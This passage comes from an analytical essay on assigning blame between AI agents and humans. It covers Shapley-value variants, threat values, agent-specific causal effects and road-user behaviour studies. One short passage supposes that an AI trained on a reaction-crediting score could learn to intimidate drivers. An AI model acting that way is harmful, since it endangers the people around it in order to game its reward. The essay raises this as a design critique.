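v({AI}) is 6 if the outsiders act singly and 4.67 if they act together. Each driver's share is ⅙ × (6 − v({AI})), which is 0 if the outsiders act singly and 0.67 if they act together.

When the outsiders act together, the calculation splits the 4 units of harm that coordination would have avoided, assigning two thirds to the AI and one sixth to each driver. The split is the same in the glove game, a standard textbook case that *Hodge Allocation for Cooperative Rewards* (Lim, 2023) uses to explain the Shapley formula. One player has a left-hand glove, two others each have a right-hand glove, and only a pair is worth anything. The owner of the left-hand glove gets two thirds because no pair is possible without it. On the blocked road, the AI is similarly indispensable to the avoidable harm, while either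 driver's usual behaviour is enough to prevent coordination.

The formula leaves out facts that determine whether the drivers deserve any of the blame. Two strangers who had no way to contact each other could not have coordinated, so it would be unfair to blame them for failing to. If the drivers worked for the same haulage firm and had radios, assigning 0.67 to each would look more reasonable.

### Why there are several extended Shapley values

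Economists have proposed several ways to extend the Shapley value to games with externalities. The two used above are the externality-free value, in which all outsiders act alone, and the McQuillin value, in which they form one group. In *Steady Marginality*, Skibski (2011) describes them as opposite extremes that bound many of the other proposals.

The disagreement is about how to define an agent's marginal contribution, which is a group's value with the agent minus its value without. With externalities, the value without the agent depends on whether the agent then stays alone or joins another group, since either can affect the people it left. Supporters of the externality-free value count only the effect of leaving and treat any later merger as a separate event. Skibski replies that in some settings, such as party politics or the oil industry, new groups rarely form, so it is more natural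 to assume that an agent that leaves one group joins another.

*The Shapley Axiomatization for Values in Partition Function Games* (Skibski, Michalak and Wooldridge, 2018) proves that this is the only gap the axioms leave. Once each possible destination of a departing agent has a fixed probability, Shapley's four original axioms again determine a single value. So an investigator who wants a unique answer has to supply a theory of how people regroup.

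The choice makes a large difference on the blocked road. Skibski (2019), in *Complexity of Computing the Shapley Value in Games with Externalities*, lists five well-established extensions that are not equivalent. Applying his definitions to the road gives the following shares of the harm:

| Extended value | How it treats the two drivers when both are outsiders | AI | Each driver |
|---|---|---|---|
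| Externality-free | always separate | 6 | 0 |
| Hu–Yang | together with weight 0.4 | 5.47 | 0.27 |
| Stochastic Shapley | together with weight 0.5 | 5.33 | 0.33 |
| McQuillin | always together | 4.67 | 0.67 |
| Myerson | some groupings count negatively | 3.33 | 1.33 |

The Hu–Yang value and the stochastic Shapley value are averages. The Hu–Yang value generally gives more weight to divisions into many groups, and the stochastic Shapley value gives more weight to divisions with large groups. Myerson's value does not correspond to any prediction about the drivers, because its weights can be negative. It assigns 2.67 of the harm to two people who would have done none if the AI had kept the road clear.

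Regrouping also affects shares indirectly. In an example from Skibski's 2011 paper, three players have values of 4, 2 and 3 when everyone is alone, and these fall to 2, 0 and 2 when the other two players join forces. Player 3's share of the total rises from 3.33 to 3.67 because its value falls by only 1, while the others' values each fall by 2. If those values were harms, better cooperation among outsiders would have raised one party's blame even though that party did nothing differently.

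Accounting for how outsiders group themselves also takes more computation. Ten agents can form 1,024 coalitions, but there are 115,975 ways to divide them into groups. Skibski studied two compact representations of such games and found that, unless P = NP, only the McQuillin value has an efficient exact algorithm for both. This efficiency is a practical reason to use the McQuillin value, but a poor reason to assume that strangers would act as a single group.

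### Beliefs about how outsiders group themselves

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs*, replace the fixed conventions with a probability distribution. A coalition S assigns a probability h(P) to each division P that contains it, and its value is the expectation

Vʰ(S) = Σ h(P) · V(S, P).

The two extreme conventions are special cases in which S is certain that outsiders will stay separate or certain that they will all unite. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos do not require the beliefs to be accurate. They suggest that with many players, nobody can work out how the rest will group themselves, so people will use a rule of thumb.

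Their results are about the core of a game, the set of divisions that no coalition can improve on by breaking away. In games where players are interchangeable and mergers among outsiders help a coalition, they prove that the core is not empty if the coalition's beliefs become suitably pessimistic as the number of players grows. They justify this pessimism by reasoning that larger numbers make it harder for outsiders to form big groups. They do not discuss Shapley shares, but their expected value can be used in the Shapley formula. If the two drivers would have coordinated with probability p, then v({AI}) is 6 − 4p, the AI's share is 6 − 4p/3 and each driver's is 2p/3. At p = 0.5 the AI bears 5.33.

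This replaces a choice between conventions with a probability that evidence could inform. An investigator could observe, for example, how often drivers who meet a blocked road let one another through. The probability has to come from such observations, because the operator of the AI shouldn't be able to lower its share of the harm by believing that bystanders coordinate well. A coalition deciding whether to break away can act on its own beliefs, even mistaken ones, because it will bear the consequences.

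The literature on the core also contains a pessimistic convention, dating from 1959, in which outsiders do whatever minimises the coalition's payoff. Mu and Najib perform almost the same calculation, but their coalition value is a harm, so outsiders who minimise it are being as helpful as possible rather than hostile.

### Harms that either party would have caused alone

Some methods also assume that the coalition values have a particular shape. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2021), in *SHAQ*, present a training method that learns Shapley credits for a team over many steps. They model the team as a "Markov convex game", in which any two groups with no members in common can achieve at least as much together as they can separately:

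max V(C ∪ D) ≥ max V(C) + max V(D).

Each maximum is over the policies the group could follow. Wang and colleagues then define the Markov core as the set of payoff divisions that give every group at least what it could earn alone, so that no group gains by leaving. Their theorem is that the Shapley value lies in this core, and they intend it to explain why agents who learn from Shapley credits settle on the policy that is best for the whole team.

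The inequality as written is too weak for this theorem. In the blocked-road example, suppose the drivers act together whenever both are outsiders. Merging groups with no common members then never lowers the total, so the example satisfies the inequality. Yet the AI and one driver cause a harm of 6 by themselves, while their Shapley shares add up to 5.33. The theorem needs the standard, stronger form of convexity, in which an agent adds at least as much to a large group as to a smaller one inside it. The example fails this condition because a driver adds 4 to the AI alone but nothing once the other driver has joined.

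For harm, being in the core means that every group bears at least the harm it would have caused alone. The shares in the junction case meet this condition under Mu and Najib's convention, since the AI's share of 0.64 exceeds the 0.48 it would have added alone, and the human's share of 0.24 exceeds the 0.08 the human would have added alone.

Many harms have the opposite shape. Suppose the AI car and the human's car both stop across the only lane to a hospital, and an ambulance arrives late. Either car would have blocked the lane without the other, and an absent car keeps clear. If the delay counts as a harm of 1, then

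- v({AI, human}) = 1
- v({AI}) = 1
- v({human}) = 1
- v(∅) = 0

The two parties cause 1 unit of harm together, which is less than the 2 they would cause if each acted alone on a separate occasion, so the inequality fails. The core is empty because each party would have to bear at least 1 unit and there is only 1 to bear. Reversing the requirement, so that nobody bears more than the harm they would have caused alone, would allow an equal split here. But it would rule out every full division of the harm at the junction, where the separate harms add up to 0.56 and the total is 0.88.

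The difference reward is 1 − 1 = 0 for each car, since removing either one leaves the lane blocked. The AI's COMA advantage is also 0 under any policy, because the AI's action makes no difference while the human's car is there. Both methods therefore attribute none of the harm to either party, even though a harm occurred. In training, these values would give neither car an incentive to move.

This is the same double counting that made the difference rewards at the junction add up to 1.2. At the hospital, the joint part is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 because the two separate contributions overlap completely, and counting that −1 in both scores cancels all the blame.

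The Shapley value gives each party ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5, because a party that joins first causes the delay and a party that joins second adds nothing. Mu and Najib also find both parties responsible, before calculating any values. They use the "necessary element of a sufficient set" test from law and philosophy, under which an agent is responsible if it belongs to some group whose actions guarantee the outcome but would not guarantee it without that agent. Each car passes the test as a group of one because its actions alone guarantee the delay.

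Half each is a better answer than nothing, but the AI's share shrinks as more people do the same thing. If nine human drivers had also stopped in the lane, its share would be 0.1. An AI that does harm only where others are already doing the same harm will get a low score, even though it would have done all the damage by itself. Someone deciding whether the AI is safe to deploy should look at v({AI}) as well as its share.

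Tools designed to detect overlap can also misclassify it. MACIE calculates an interaction score for each pair of agents by taking the effect of removing both and subtracting the effects of removing each one separately. Weinberg interprets a positive score as cooperation and a negative score as interference or redundancy. If nobody else's behaviour changes, the two blocking cars score 1 − 0 − 0 = 1, which would count as cooperation although they are perfectly redundant. The junction, with braking as the baseline, scores 0.88 − 0.8 − 0.4 = −0.32, which would count as interference or redundancy although each driver made the other's action more dangerous.

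All of these results also assume that everyone ends up in one group. Wang (2024), in *Shapley Value Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, justifies using Shapley credits in training by treating a team with one shared reward as a Markov convex game in which all agents have joined the grand coalition, the group of everybody. Bystanders have not joined any group. Lim extends the Shapley value to groups that stay incomplete, but the extension works poorly for assigning blame. In the version of the junction example where an absent car is not on the road at all, a crash requires both cars. For the state in which only the AI is present, Lim's formulas assign the AI ¼ and the human −¼, which gives the AI a debt and the human a credit even though no harm has occurred.

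### Values based on threats

We can avoid choosing a convention for bystanders with different aims by using a value designed for games in which everyone has their own payoff. *Cooperative strategic games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2021) studies such a value, building on work by Shapley, John Nash and John Harsanyi. The value assumes that players can make binding agreements and pay one another, so they choose the actions that maximise their total payoff and divide it according to what each group could threaten.

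For each group S, imagine a contest between S and everybody else. The score is the total payoff of the members of S minus the total payoff of the outsiders. S tries to raise it and the outsiders, acting as one, try to lower it. The result under best play is d(S), the threat power of S. For the group of everybody there are no opponents, and d(N) is the largest total payoff available. Kohlberg and Neyman (2018), in *Games of threats*, show that analogues of Shapley's axioms determine a unique value for such a system, in which one side's threat power is always the negative of the other's. To find player i's value, average d(S) over all groups of a given size that include i, and then average the results over all sizes from 1 to n. With two players this is

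value of i = ½ × d(N) + ½ × d({i}).

Suppose that driving on at the junction saves each party time worth 2, and that the human loses 10 in a crash. The AI's operator loses 10 in a crash in one case and 2 in another, where perhaps the car is sturdy and carries no passengers. The table shows payoffs, so higher is better.

| AI car | Human driver | Human's payoff | Operator's payoff if a crash costs it 10 | Operator's payoff if a crash costs it 2 |
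|---|---|---|---|---|
| drives on | drives on | −8 | −8 | 0 |
| drives on | brakes | −6 | −4 | 0.8 |
| brakes | drives on | 0 | −2 | −0.4 |
| brakes | brakes | −1.2 | −1.2 | −0.24 |

In both cases the best total comes from the AI braking while the human drives on, since the AI's brakes are better.

If each party loses 10 in a crash, the best total is −2. Neither can gain an advantage by threatening a crash, since it would hurt both equally, so both threat powers are 0. Each party's value is therefore −1, which they reach when the human pays the operator 1 for giving way.

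If the operator loses only 2 in a crash, the best total is −0.4. The AI can now threaten to drive on. The human's best reply is to brake, which leaves the operator at 0.8 and the human at −6, so the AI's threat power is 6.8. The operator's value is ½ × (−0.4 + 6.8) = 3.2. The human's value for the same courtesy is now ½ × (−0.4 − 6.8) = −3.6.

These figures are sensible predictions about a negotiation. In a 2017 working paper with the same title, Kohlberg and Neyman explain that the value reflects both a player's ability to inflict losses on others and what such "spoilers" lose by doing so. The threat is therefore worthless when the operator has as much to lose as the human. Under one of the paper's axioms, all players receive the same amount if no group has an effective threat, meaning a positive threat power. Kohlberg and Neyman recommend the value for studying side payments that people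 make in response to threats.

The figures would be perverse as a measure of blame, because the party that can do more damage while losing less itself is entitled to a larger payment from its potential victim. They also don't depend on what happened, since the value evaluates each player's position before anyone acts. The operator's 3.2 is the same whether the AI braked, drove on or caused a crash.

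*Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (Chen, Richley and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to stochastic games, in which players act repeatedly and their actions change the situation they face next. It defines two versions, HS-S and Coco-S. HS-S has each group play the rest of the game against everyone else, then averages the resulting threat powers. Coco-S calculates the one-step value in every state, counting the values of later states as part of the payoffs, and repeats this until the values are consistent. A threat in Coco-S therefore lasts for one step, after which everyone expects the agreed values to apply.

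The two versions, HS-S and Coco-S, always give the same result for two players, but Chen and colleagues give a three-player game in which they differ. HS-S is the only value that satisfies their extension of the axioms. Coco-S fails the axiom about balanced threats, but its practical advantage is that it produces a schedule of payments for each state that makes cooperation worthwhile. In tests on small grid games, the two values usually ranked the players' strength in the same order but sometimes assigned them substantially different payments. So even for bargaining power, moving from a single decision to a longer interaction means having to choose a definition again.

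Threat values also rely on an assumption about what outsiders do, which is that everyone outside a group unites against it. With one AI and two strangers on a blocked road, the AI's threat power is what it could achieve against the two strangers working as a perfectly coordinated team. This is the same convention that penalized the drivers for failing to coordinate.

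## Counting harm when people react to the AI

Difference rewards and COMA keep everyone else's recorded action, so they can be computed without specifying what an absent driver would do. But keeping a person's action fixed assumes they would have done the same thing if the AI had acted differently, which is also a strong assumption when they chose that action with the AI in mind.

Suppose the AI braked at the junction this time. The human had learned that AI cars give way, expected this one to do so, and drove on. The crash risk was 0.2. To find the AI's difference reward, an investigator replaces braking with driving on and keeps the human's action the same. Both cars then drive on and the risk is 1. The difference reward is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, so braking seems to have prevented 0.8 of harm.

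But if the AI car had driven on, the human would have braked, and the risk would have been 0.6. The AI's braking therefore reduced the risk by only 0.4. COMA makes the same error. If the AI brakes half the time, its advantage from braking is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 when the human's action is held fixed, but 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2 when the human responds to the AI.

Holding the human's action fixed also hides the risk that the AI's caution creates. If both had braked, the risk would have been 0.12. The human took a chance because the AI was reliably cautious, and this added 0.08 to the risk.

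Whether freezing the human's action is a mistake depends on what the human was responding to. If the AI had unexpectedly driven on just this once, too late for the human to notice, the human would still have driven on, and 0.8 would be the right figure. That figure is wrong if the human could have seen the AI coming and braked. It is also wrong if the investigator wants to know what would happen with a different kind of AI car, because people would learn what to expect from that car and drive accordingly. This is usually the important question for a product that thousands of drivers encounter.

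### When more caution means more crashes

Expectations can matter more than any single action. Take the self-interested driver from the previous section, for whom driving on saves time worth 2 and a crash costs 10, and suppose this driver can't see what the AI car is doing but knows that it brakes with probability q. Driving on adds 0.08 to the crash risk if the AI brakes and 0.4 if it doesn't, so its expected cost is

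10 × [0.08q + 0.4(1 − q)] = 4 − 3.2q.

This is less than 2 when q is above 0.625. If the AI brakes 60% of the time, the human brakes and the overall risk is 0.6 × 0.12 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.312. If the AI brakes 65% of the time, the human drives on and the risk rises to 0.65 × 0.2 + 0.35 × 1 = 0.48, even though the AI is more careful. The AI would have to brake 86% of the time to bring the risk back to 0.312. If we held the human's braking fixed, the change from 60% to 65% would instead appear to cut the risk by 0.024.

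### Evidence from roads and simulators

How much this matters depends on whether people behave differently near automated vehicles. Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, used the game of chicken to predict that they would. In that game, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A pedestrian at a crossing plays a similar game with each approaching car. As Millard-Ball (2016) explains in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, pedestrians now usually give way even when they have priority, because they have far more to lose and the driver might be drunk or distracted. An automated car is never drunk or distracted, and it obeys the law. If it has room to stop, a pedestrian can safely step out in front of it, and may gain by acting unpredictably to make it slow down. Millard-Ball expected this to make automated cars slow in dense cities.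 The argument is about incentives and does not measure how many people would act on them.

The experiment closest to the junction example is a virtual-reality study that Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026) analyse in *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*. Fifty drivers met automated cars at a four-way intersection with yield signs. One type of car always yielded, one never did, and one imitated human drivers. The human crossed first in 151 of 199 trials with the car that always yielded, 116 of 200 with the car that imitated human drivers, and 10 of 195 with the car that never yielded.

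These counts don't isolate the human's reaction, because a car that waits lets the human go first even if the human does nothing differently. So Broaddus and colleagues also estimated how drivers' acceleration depended on the recent positions of both cars. Where it was unclear who had priority, drivers accelerated earlier when facing the yielding car. But in one scenario where the automated car went first, drivers accelerated towards the type that never yielded, apparently expecting it to clear the intersection quickly, and braked for the other two types. An investigator therefore can't assume that an assertive AI makes people cautious.

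Evidence from real roads is larger in scale but harder to interpret. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) uses recordings from the robotaxi operator Waymo to compare 706 cases of drivers cutting in front of its cars with 3,172 cases of drivers cutting in front of human drivers. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of Waymo cars and 9.57 metres in front of human drivers, and a difference remained at similar speeds. But gaps under 5 metres were rarer in front of Waymo cars, at 9.1% against 14.4%.

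Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations. Drivers may be exploiting a car that they know will give way, or they may have correctly judged that it brakes reliably and that a shorter gap is safe. The two would look the same in the data but suggest different amounts of blame. The researchers also acknowledge that Waymo cars leave more space ahead of them, which may itself change which gaps drivers take.

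Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, put 27 pedestrians in front of a real automated vehicle, 20 times each. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, the pedestrians took small steps, and a passenger could cut the power. The software sometimes kept the vehicle going so that pedestrians could not count on it to slow down. Pedestrians crossed first in 57% of the recorded moments of conflict. They behaved as if a collision was only as bad as a three-second delay, although this figure may partly reflect discomfort at near misses, which the study's model counts as collisions.

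The passenger had to make three emergency stops. All three pedestrians involved said that they had been deliberately testing the passenger and would have been less aggressive without this safeguard, so they were reacting to the safeguard as well as to the vehicle. The experiment had no human-driven vehicle for comparison, so it cannot show whether people are bolder with automated ones.

Surveys disagree on how people would behave around automated vehicles. According to *Wait or cross?* (2026), a study of how pedestrians respond to automated trucks, an Australian survey of 493 people by Zhao and colleagues (2022) found that people were more willing to make risky crossings in front of automated vehicles. He, Xia and Dai (2025) surveyed road users in Wuhan for *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles*. Drivers in that survey said they would be slightly less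 aggressive towards automated vehicles, and the difference for pedestrians and cyclists was not statistically significant. However, the Wuhan study's measure of aggressiveness averages only the answers from "moderately likely" to "very likely", so it leaves out everyone who said an aggressive move was unlikely. Both surveys asked people what they would do and did not observe their behaviour.

*Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) cites an earlier finding that drivers treated automated vehicles differently only when they could identify them by sight. This suggests that drivers respond partly to a vehicle's reputation, which a record of its movements on one occasion does not include.

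An apparent reaction to the AI can also have another cause. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, had 63 people drive in a simulator while the share of automated trucks among the vehicles it generated rose from 20% to 80%. The share of following time that drivers spent less than 1.5 seconds behind the vehicle in front fell from 28.5% to 18.1%. This happened because drivers were behind trucks more often (48% of the time, up from 8%), not because they had become more careful. They always left more room behind trucks, and the gap they left behind each type of vehicle did not change. The trucks were 15 metres long, so their size may explain the larger gaps better than their automation does.

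Across these studies, some drivers adjusted to automated vehicles, but the direction and size of the change depended on the situation. An investigator would therefore need evidence about people at similar junctions before using 0.4 instead of 0.8.

### Three versions of a medical decision

Once we have estimated how people respond to the AI, we need to separate the part of its effect that comes through their responses from the rest. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to do this. Its main example is the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An AI suggests a treatment at each step, and a clinician either accepts it or overrides it with another.

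Suppose the AI suggested treatment C and the patient died. An investigator estimates that the patient would probably have lived if the AI had suggested treatment E. It might seem that E was the better treatment. But perhaps E is no better than C, and the clinician would have overridden it with something that worked. To find out how much of the effect passes through the clinician, Triantafyllou and colleagues compare three versions of events:

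1. The AI suggests E. Everything then unfolds naturally, and the investigator notes what the clinician does.
2. The AI suggests C, as it really did. The investigator notes what the AI does from then on.
3. The AI again suggests C and repeats its later actions from the second version, while the clinician repeats the actions from the first.

The clinician-specific effect is the difference in outcome between the third version and what really happened. The AI behaves the same way in both, so any difference must come from the clinician's changed behaviour.

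The third version is needed because simpler comparisons fail when the AI and the clinician keep responding to each other. An older approach, path-specific effects, measures a cause's influence on an outcome through some routes while blocking others. Blocking the AI's direct influence on the patient misses any effect that passes through a clinician who ignores the AI's suggestions but responds to changes in the patient's condition. Leaving that route open can attribute part of the effect to a clinician who never overrides the AI.

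In the first version of the junction example, the AI drives on and the human brakes. In the second, the AI brakes and the human drives on. In the third, both brake, and the risk is 0.12. The human-specific effect of switching the AI from braking to driving on is therefore 0.12 − 0.2 = −0.08. This is the extra risk the human took because the AI braked, with the sign reversed.

These are averages over all encounters like this one. Triantafyllou and colleagues analyse individual cases, so they also keep chance events consistent with what happened. Suppose the AI braked, the human drove on and the cars crashed. The AI's car must have skidded. If the AI had driven on instead, the human would have braked, with a 0.4 chance of stopping. So, in this case, driving on would have lowered the probability of a crash from 1 to 0.6, entirely because of the human's reaction.

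Braking lowers the overall risk from 0.6 to 0.2, even though it looks like the worse choice in every such crash. This is because the AI's car stops in 80% of encounters, and in those cases driving on would have raised the risk from 0 to 0.6. The average effect of driving on is 0.2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.4. Someone who investigated only the crashes would miss the larger group of cases in which braking helped.

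### What the sepsis simulation found

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested their measure on simulated patients, each described by four vital signs and whether the patient had diabetes. The AI chose among eight combinations of antibiotics, drugs that raise blood pressure and mechanical ventilation, and a simulated clinician could accept its choice or replace it. The aim was to keep the patient alive for 20 rounds or discharge them sooner. To give the clinician a reason to intervene, the researchers trained the AI on a slightly inaccurate model that overstated the benefit of antibiotics and understated that of the blood-pressure drugs. A trust parameter, μ, controlled how readily the clinician accepted the AI's suggestions.

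The researchers collected 100 runs in which treatment failed at each level of trust. They then tried every alternative to every action by either party and kept the 9,197 that would have raised the probability of success by at least 0.8. At a trust level of 0.6, close to 40% of the AI's alternatives with a total effect above 0.8 also had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. In these cases, changing only what the clinician did would have rescued most of the failed treatments.

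The average clinician-specific effect fell as trust increased, reaching zero when the clinician accepted everything. The path-specific measure still gave a positive effect at that point, even though the clinician was making no decisions of their own.

The 40% figure covers only failed runs and changes that would almost certainly have helped, so it is weak evidence of how often an AI's ordinary mistakes act through a clinician. The clinician was also a computer program with a fixed tendency to override the AI. The simulator supplied the probabilities needed for the calculation, but someone investigating a real hospital would have to estimate them from data, which may not be possible.

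### Dividing the effect between people and circumstances

The clinician-specific effect covers one route from the AI's action to the outcome. A follow-up by Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, divides the whole effect between the responses of all the agents and changes in their environment, such as the patient's condition. The formula is

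total effect = effect through agents − reverse effect through the environment.

The investigator calculates the effect through agents as before, but takes everyone's later actions from the alternative version of events. To calculate the reverse effect, the investigator starts from the alternative version, keeps everyone's later actions, and undoes only the changed action's direct influence on the environment.

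For an AI that drives on at the junction instead of braking, the effect through the human is −0.08. The reverse effect, which compares two cases in which the human brakes, is 0.12 − 0.6 = −0.48. Subtracting the reverse effect from the effect through the human gives a total of −0.08 − (−0.48) = 0.4, as expected.

Adding the human's part to the AI's effect with the human's real action held fixed gives a total that is 0.32 too high. This frozen-action effect, which is the difference reward with its sign reversed, is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the sum is −0.08 + 0.8 = 0.72. The excess is the joint risk from the first section, which arises only when both drive on. That happens in neither the real encounter nor the realistic alternative, but freezing the human's action brings it into the calculation.

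The formula is one of two consistent ways to divide the total. An investigator could instead measure the effect of the human's reaction with the AI driving on, which is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, and add the frozen-action effect of 0.8. The total is again 0.4. The effect of the human's reaction is therefore 0.08 or 0.4 in size, depending on what the AI is doing when the investigator measures it. Triantafyllou and colleagues' version has the advantage of measuring the reaction against the AI's real action, but the total alone does not require that choice.

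In the sepsis example, the clinician followed the AI's advice at step 10 of a treatment that later failed. Replacing ventilation with a blood-pressure drug at that step would have given an 82% chance of success. Of this total effect, 45.6% passes through the later actions of the clinician and the AI, and 54.4% through the patient's condition.

Shapley values then divide the agents' part of the effect between the AI and the clinician. The value of a coalition is the effect that passes through its members when everyone else repeats their recorded actions. Here the AI's later responses account for 26.5% of the total effect and the clinician's for 19.1%. In tests on 8,728 alternative actions, the Shapley shares always added up to the combined effect, while the sum of the AI-specific and clinician-specific effects differed from it by as much as 95%.

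These methods can still mislead when an AI works by giving instructions. In another test, a language model directed two simulated robots that collected and delivered objects. The researchers forced one robot to pick up a different object, and the language model responded by sending it to a different destination. The Shapley calculation assigned the agents' entire share of the effect to that robot and none to the language model, because only the robots' movements affected the environment directly. By the same reasoning, if an AI responded to an event by giving a person dangerous new directions and the person followed them, the calculation would assign the agents' entire share of the harm to the person.

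The part of the effect that passes through the environment is instead divided among the patient's states, according to how much knowing each state would reduce uncertainty about the effect. In the sepsis example, nearly all of this part went to the patient's condition at step 13, three steps after the decision. An investigator can use this result to identify which moment to examine, but not who was at fault for it.

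### Who is responsible for a reaction?

One view is that the AI should bear the harm from people's reactions because its designers could foresee them. Another is that people should bear it because they chose how to act. The table applies both views to the junction. Each number is the change in expected harm compared with the AI's other option, so a negative number means less harm.

| What happened | AI's own part | Human's reaction | Total |
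|---|---|---|---|
| AI brakes, human drives on | −0.48 | +0.08 | −0.40 |
| AI drives on, human brakes | +0.80 | −0.40 | +0.40 |

The AI's score is the total harm if the AI is responsible for the human's reactions, but only the harm from its own actions if the human is responsible for them.

The first view fits decisions about design. A manufacturer can observe thousands of encounters, predict how drivers will respond on average and change the car's behaviour. Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that automated cars allow at least 2 metres of extra space for drivers who cut in. A regulator also needs totals when deciding whether to allow a vehicle on the road. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (2026) found in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four American cities. This figure already includes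 the effect of any risks other people took because the cars were cautious.

But making the AI responsible for every foreseeable reaction also gives it credit for frightening people. In the second row, the AI drives through the junction and the human brakes to avoid it. Counting the human's braking halves the AI's blame, from 0.8 to 0.4. An AI trained on this score could learn to intimidate people.

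Making people responsible for their own choices avoids this, since the human in the second row gets the credit for braking. It also seems right for the pedestrians who deliberately tested the safety passenger. But it works badly when people have little real choice. On the blocked road in the previous section, the harm came from two drivers turning into the same side street. If the drivers were entirely responsible for their reactions, none of the harm would be attributed to the AI that closed the road.

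A compromise is to make the AI responsible for foreseeable reactions that add to the harm, but give it no credit when people protect themselves. The AI's scores in the two cases would then be −0.40 and +0.80, and the human's would be 0 and −0.40, so the scores in each case still add up to the total effect. This rule discourages the AI from intimidating people and from being careless about how they respond, but someone has to justify treating the two kinds of reaction differently.

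The causal figures are the same under all these rules. They show that the human's reaction added 0.08 in the first case, but not whether the human had a duty to slow down on ice or whether the AI's designers should have expected otherwise. In *Agent-Specific Effects*, Triantafyllou and colleagues warn that anyone using their measure should first check that it agrees with human intuitions and norms.

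In their follow-up, Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest combining the figures with a judgment about what each party could have predicted. The clinician in the sepsis example should perhaps have known how a treatment would affect the patient, but not how an unfamiliar version of the AI would respond. On that basis, they would assign the clinician 73.5% of the blame for the decision. The calculation does not assign anyone the remaining 26.5%, which passed through the AI's later responses. Assigning it to the AI's developer would require a separate argument that the developer should have foreseen those responses or had a duty to warn the clinician about them.

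## Blame when people's actions or presence go unrecorded

Every calculation so far began with a record of what each driver did, but after a real crash that record often has gaps. The human's car may have no data recorder, snow may have covered the tyre marks, and a driver may misremember, or lie because they know there is no evidence. A hidden action is one that affects the outcome but that the investigator can't see. People may also take less care when nobody is recording them, which matters once blame carries a penalty.

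### Did the human brake?

Suppose the AI drove on at the junction, the cars crashed, and nobody knows whether the human braked. Mu and Najib's convention, in which absent drivers minimise the risk, gives these shares:

| What the human did | Crash risk | AI's share | Human's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| braked | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0 |
| drove on | 1 | 0.64 | 0.24 |

The AI's share is higher if the human drove on (0.64) than if the human braked (0.48), because it then includes half of the joint risk. But the AI's percentage of the avoidable risk is lower if the human drove on (73%, or 0.64 out of 0.88) than if the human braked (100%, or 0.48 out of 0.48). An operator that wants its car to look good therefore has a reason to argue that the human braked if the investigator reports shares, and that the human drove on if the investigator reports percentages.

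The crash is itself evidence. It had a probability of 0.6 if the human braked and was certain otherwise. If an investigator initially thought both equally likely, the probability that the human braked falls to

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.375.

The AI's expected share is then 0.375 × 0.48 + 0.625 × 0.64 = 0.58, and the human's is 0.625 × 0.24 = 0.15.

The human's true share is either 0 or 0.24, so it can't be 0.15. An insurer that settles thousands of similar claims can still use 0.15 as an average, since the errors cancel out. In 1,000 such crashes, about 375 drivers who braked would each bear 0.15 too much, and about 625 who drove on would each bear 0.09 too little. But a driver who braked and has only this one claim has no other claims to offset the error.

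The average also depends on the initial odds. If the investigator starts out 90% sure that the human braked, the expected shares are 0.51 for the AI and 0.04 for the human. At 10%, they are 0.63 and 0.23. These odds usually come from statistics about other drivers, so a careful person bears some blame because of how strangers drive. The statistics should also describe people facing an AI that drives on. The self-interested driver from earlier, who brakes on seeing the AI keep going, would then bear no blame. Reporting both rows of the table is more informative than reporting a single average, because the rows show which AI share goes with which human share.

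### Giving each party the benefit of the doubt

In their 2021 work on blame, Triantafyllou and colleagues address the same problem for teams whose policies the investigator must estimate. They represent the investigator's knowledge as an uncertainty set. For each state, this set contains every probability distribution over the team's actions that is consistent with the evidence. They assume that it includes the true distribution. An investigator could build such a set from recorded behaviour with confidence intervals.

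The simplest approach is to pick one best guess from the set of plausible joint policies and calculate Shapley shares as if it were true. This can assign more total blame than the actual inefficiency. Choosing the plausible joint policy with the best performance prevents that, but one agent may still get more than its true share of blame.

Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore propose a stricter requirement called Blackstone consistency, after the English jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. No agent may receive more blame than it would if the investigator knew everyone's policies. This applies whether the investigator is unsure about that agent's behaviour or about other agents' behaviour. To satisfy the requirement, the investigator calculates each agent's share of blame under every plausible joint policy and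 assigns that agent the lowest.

The researchers compared the three approaches in two simulated tasks. In one, two agents steered the same character across a grid, and the second could override the first but incurred a penalty for doing so. In the other, four agents moved through a graph with two levels and earned a reward when they were evenly divided between the levels. Each approach received policy estimates containing random errors up to a set size. The best-guess approach typically over-blamed an agent, and did so more as the errors grew. The cautious approach never over-blamed anyone, but the total blame it assigned shrank as uncertainty increased. The approach that limited only the total assigned more blame than the cautious one but sometimes over-blamed an individual.

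The junction example suggests one reason why best guesses tend to assign too much blame. A human who always brakes has a true share of 0, so any error in estimating how often they brake can only make their estimated share too high. An estimate of 90%, for example, gives a share of 0.024.

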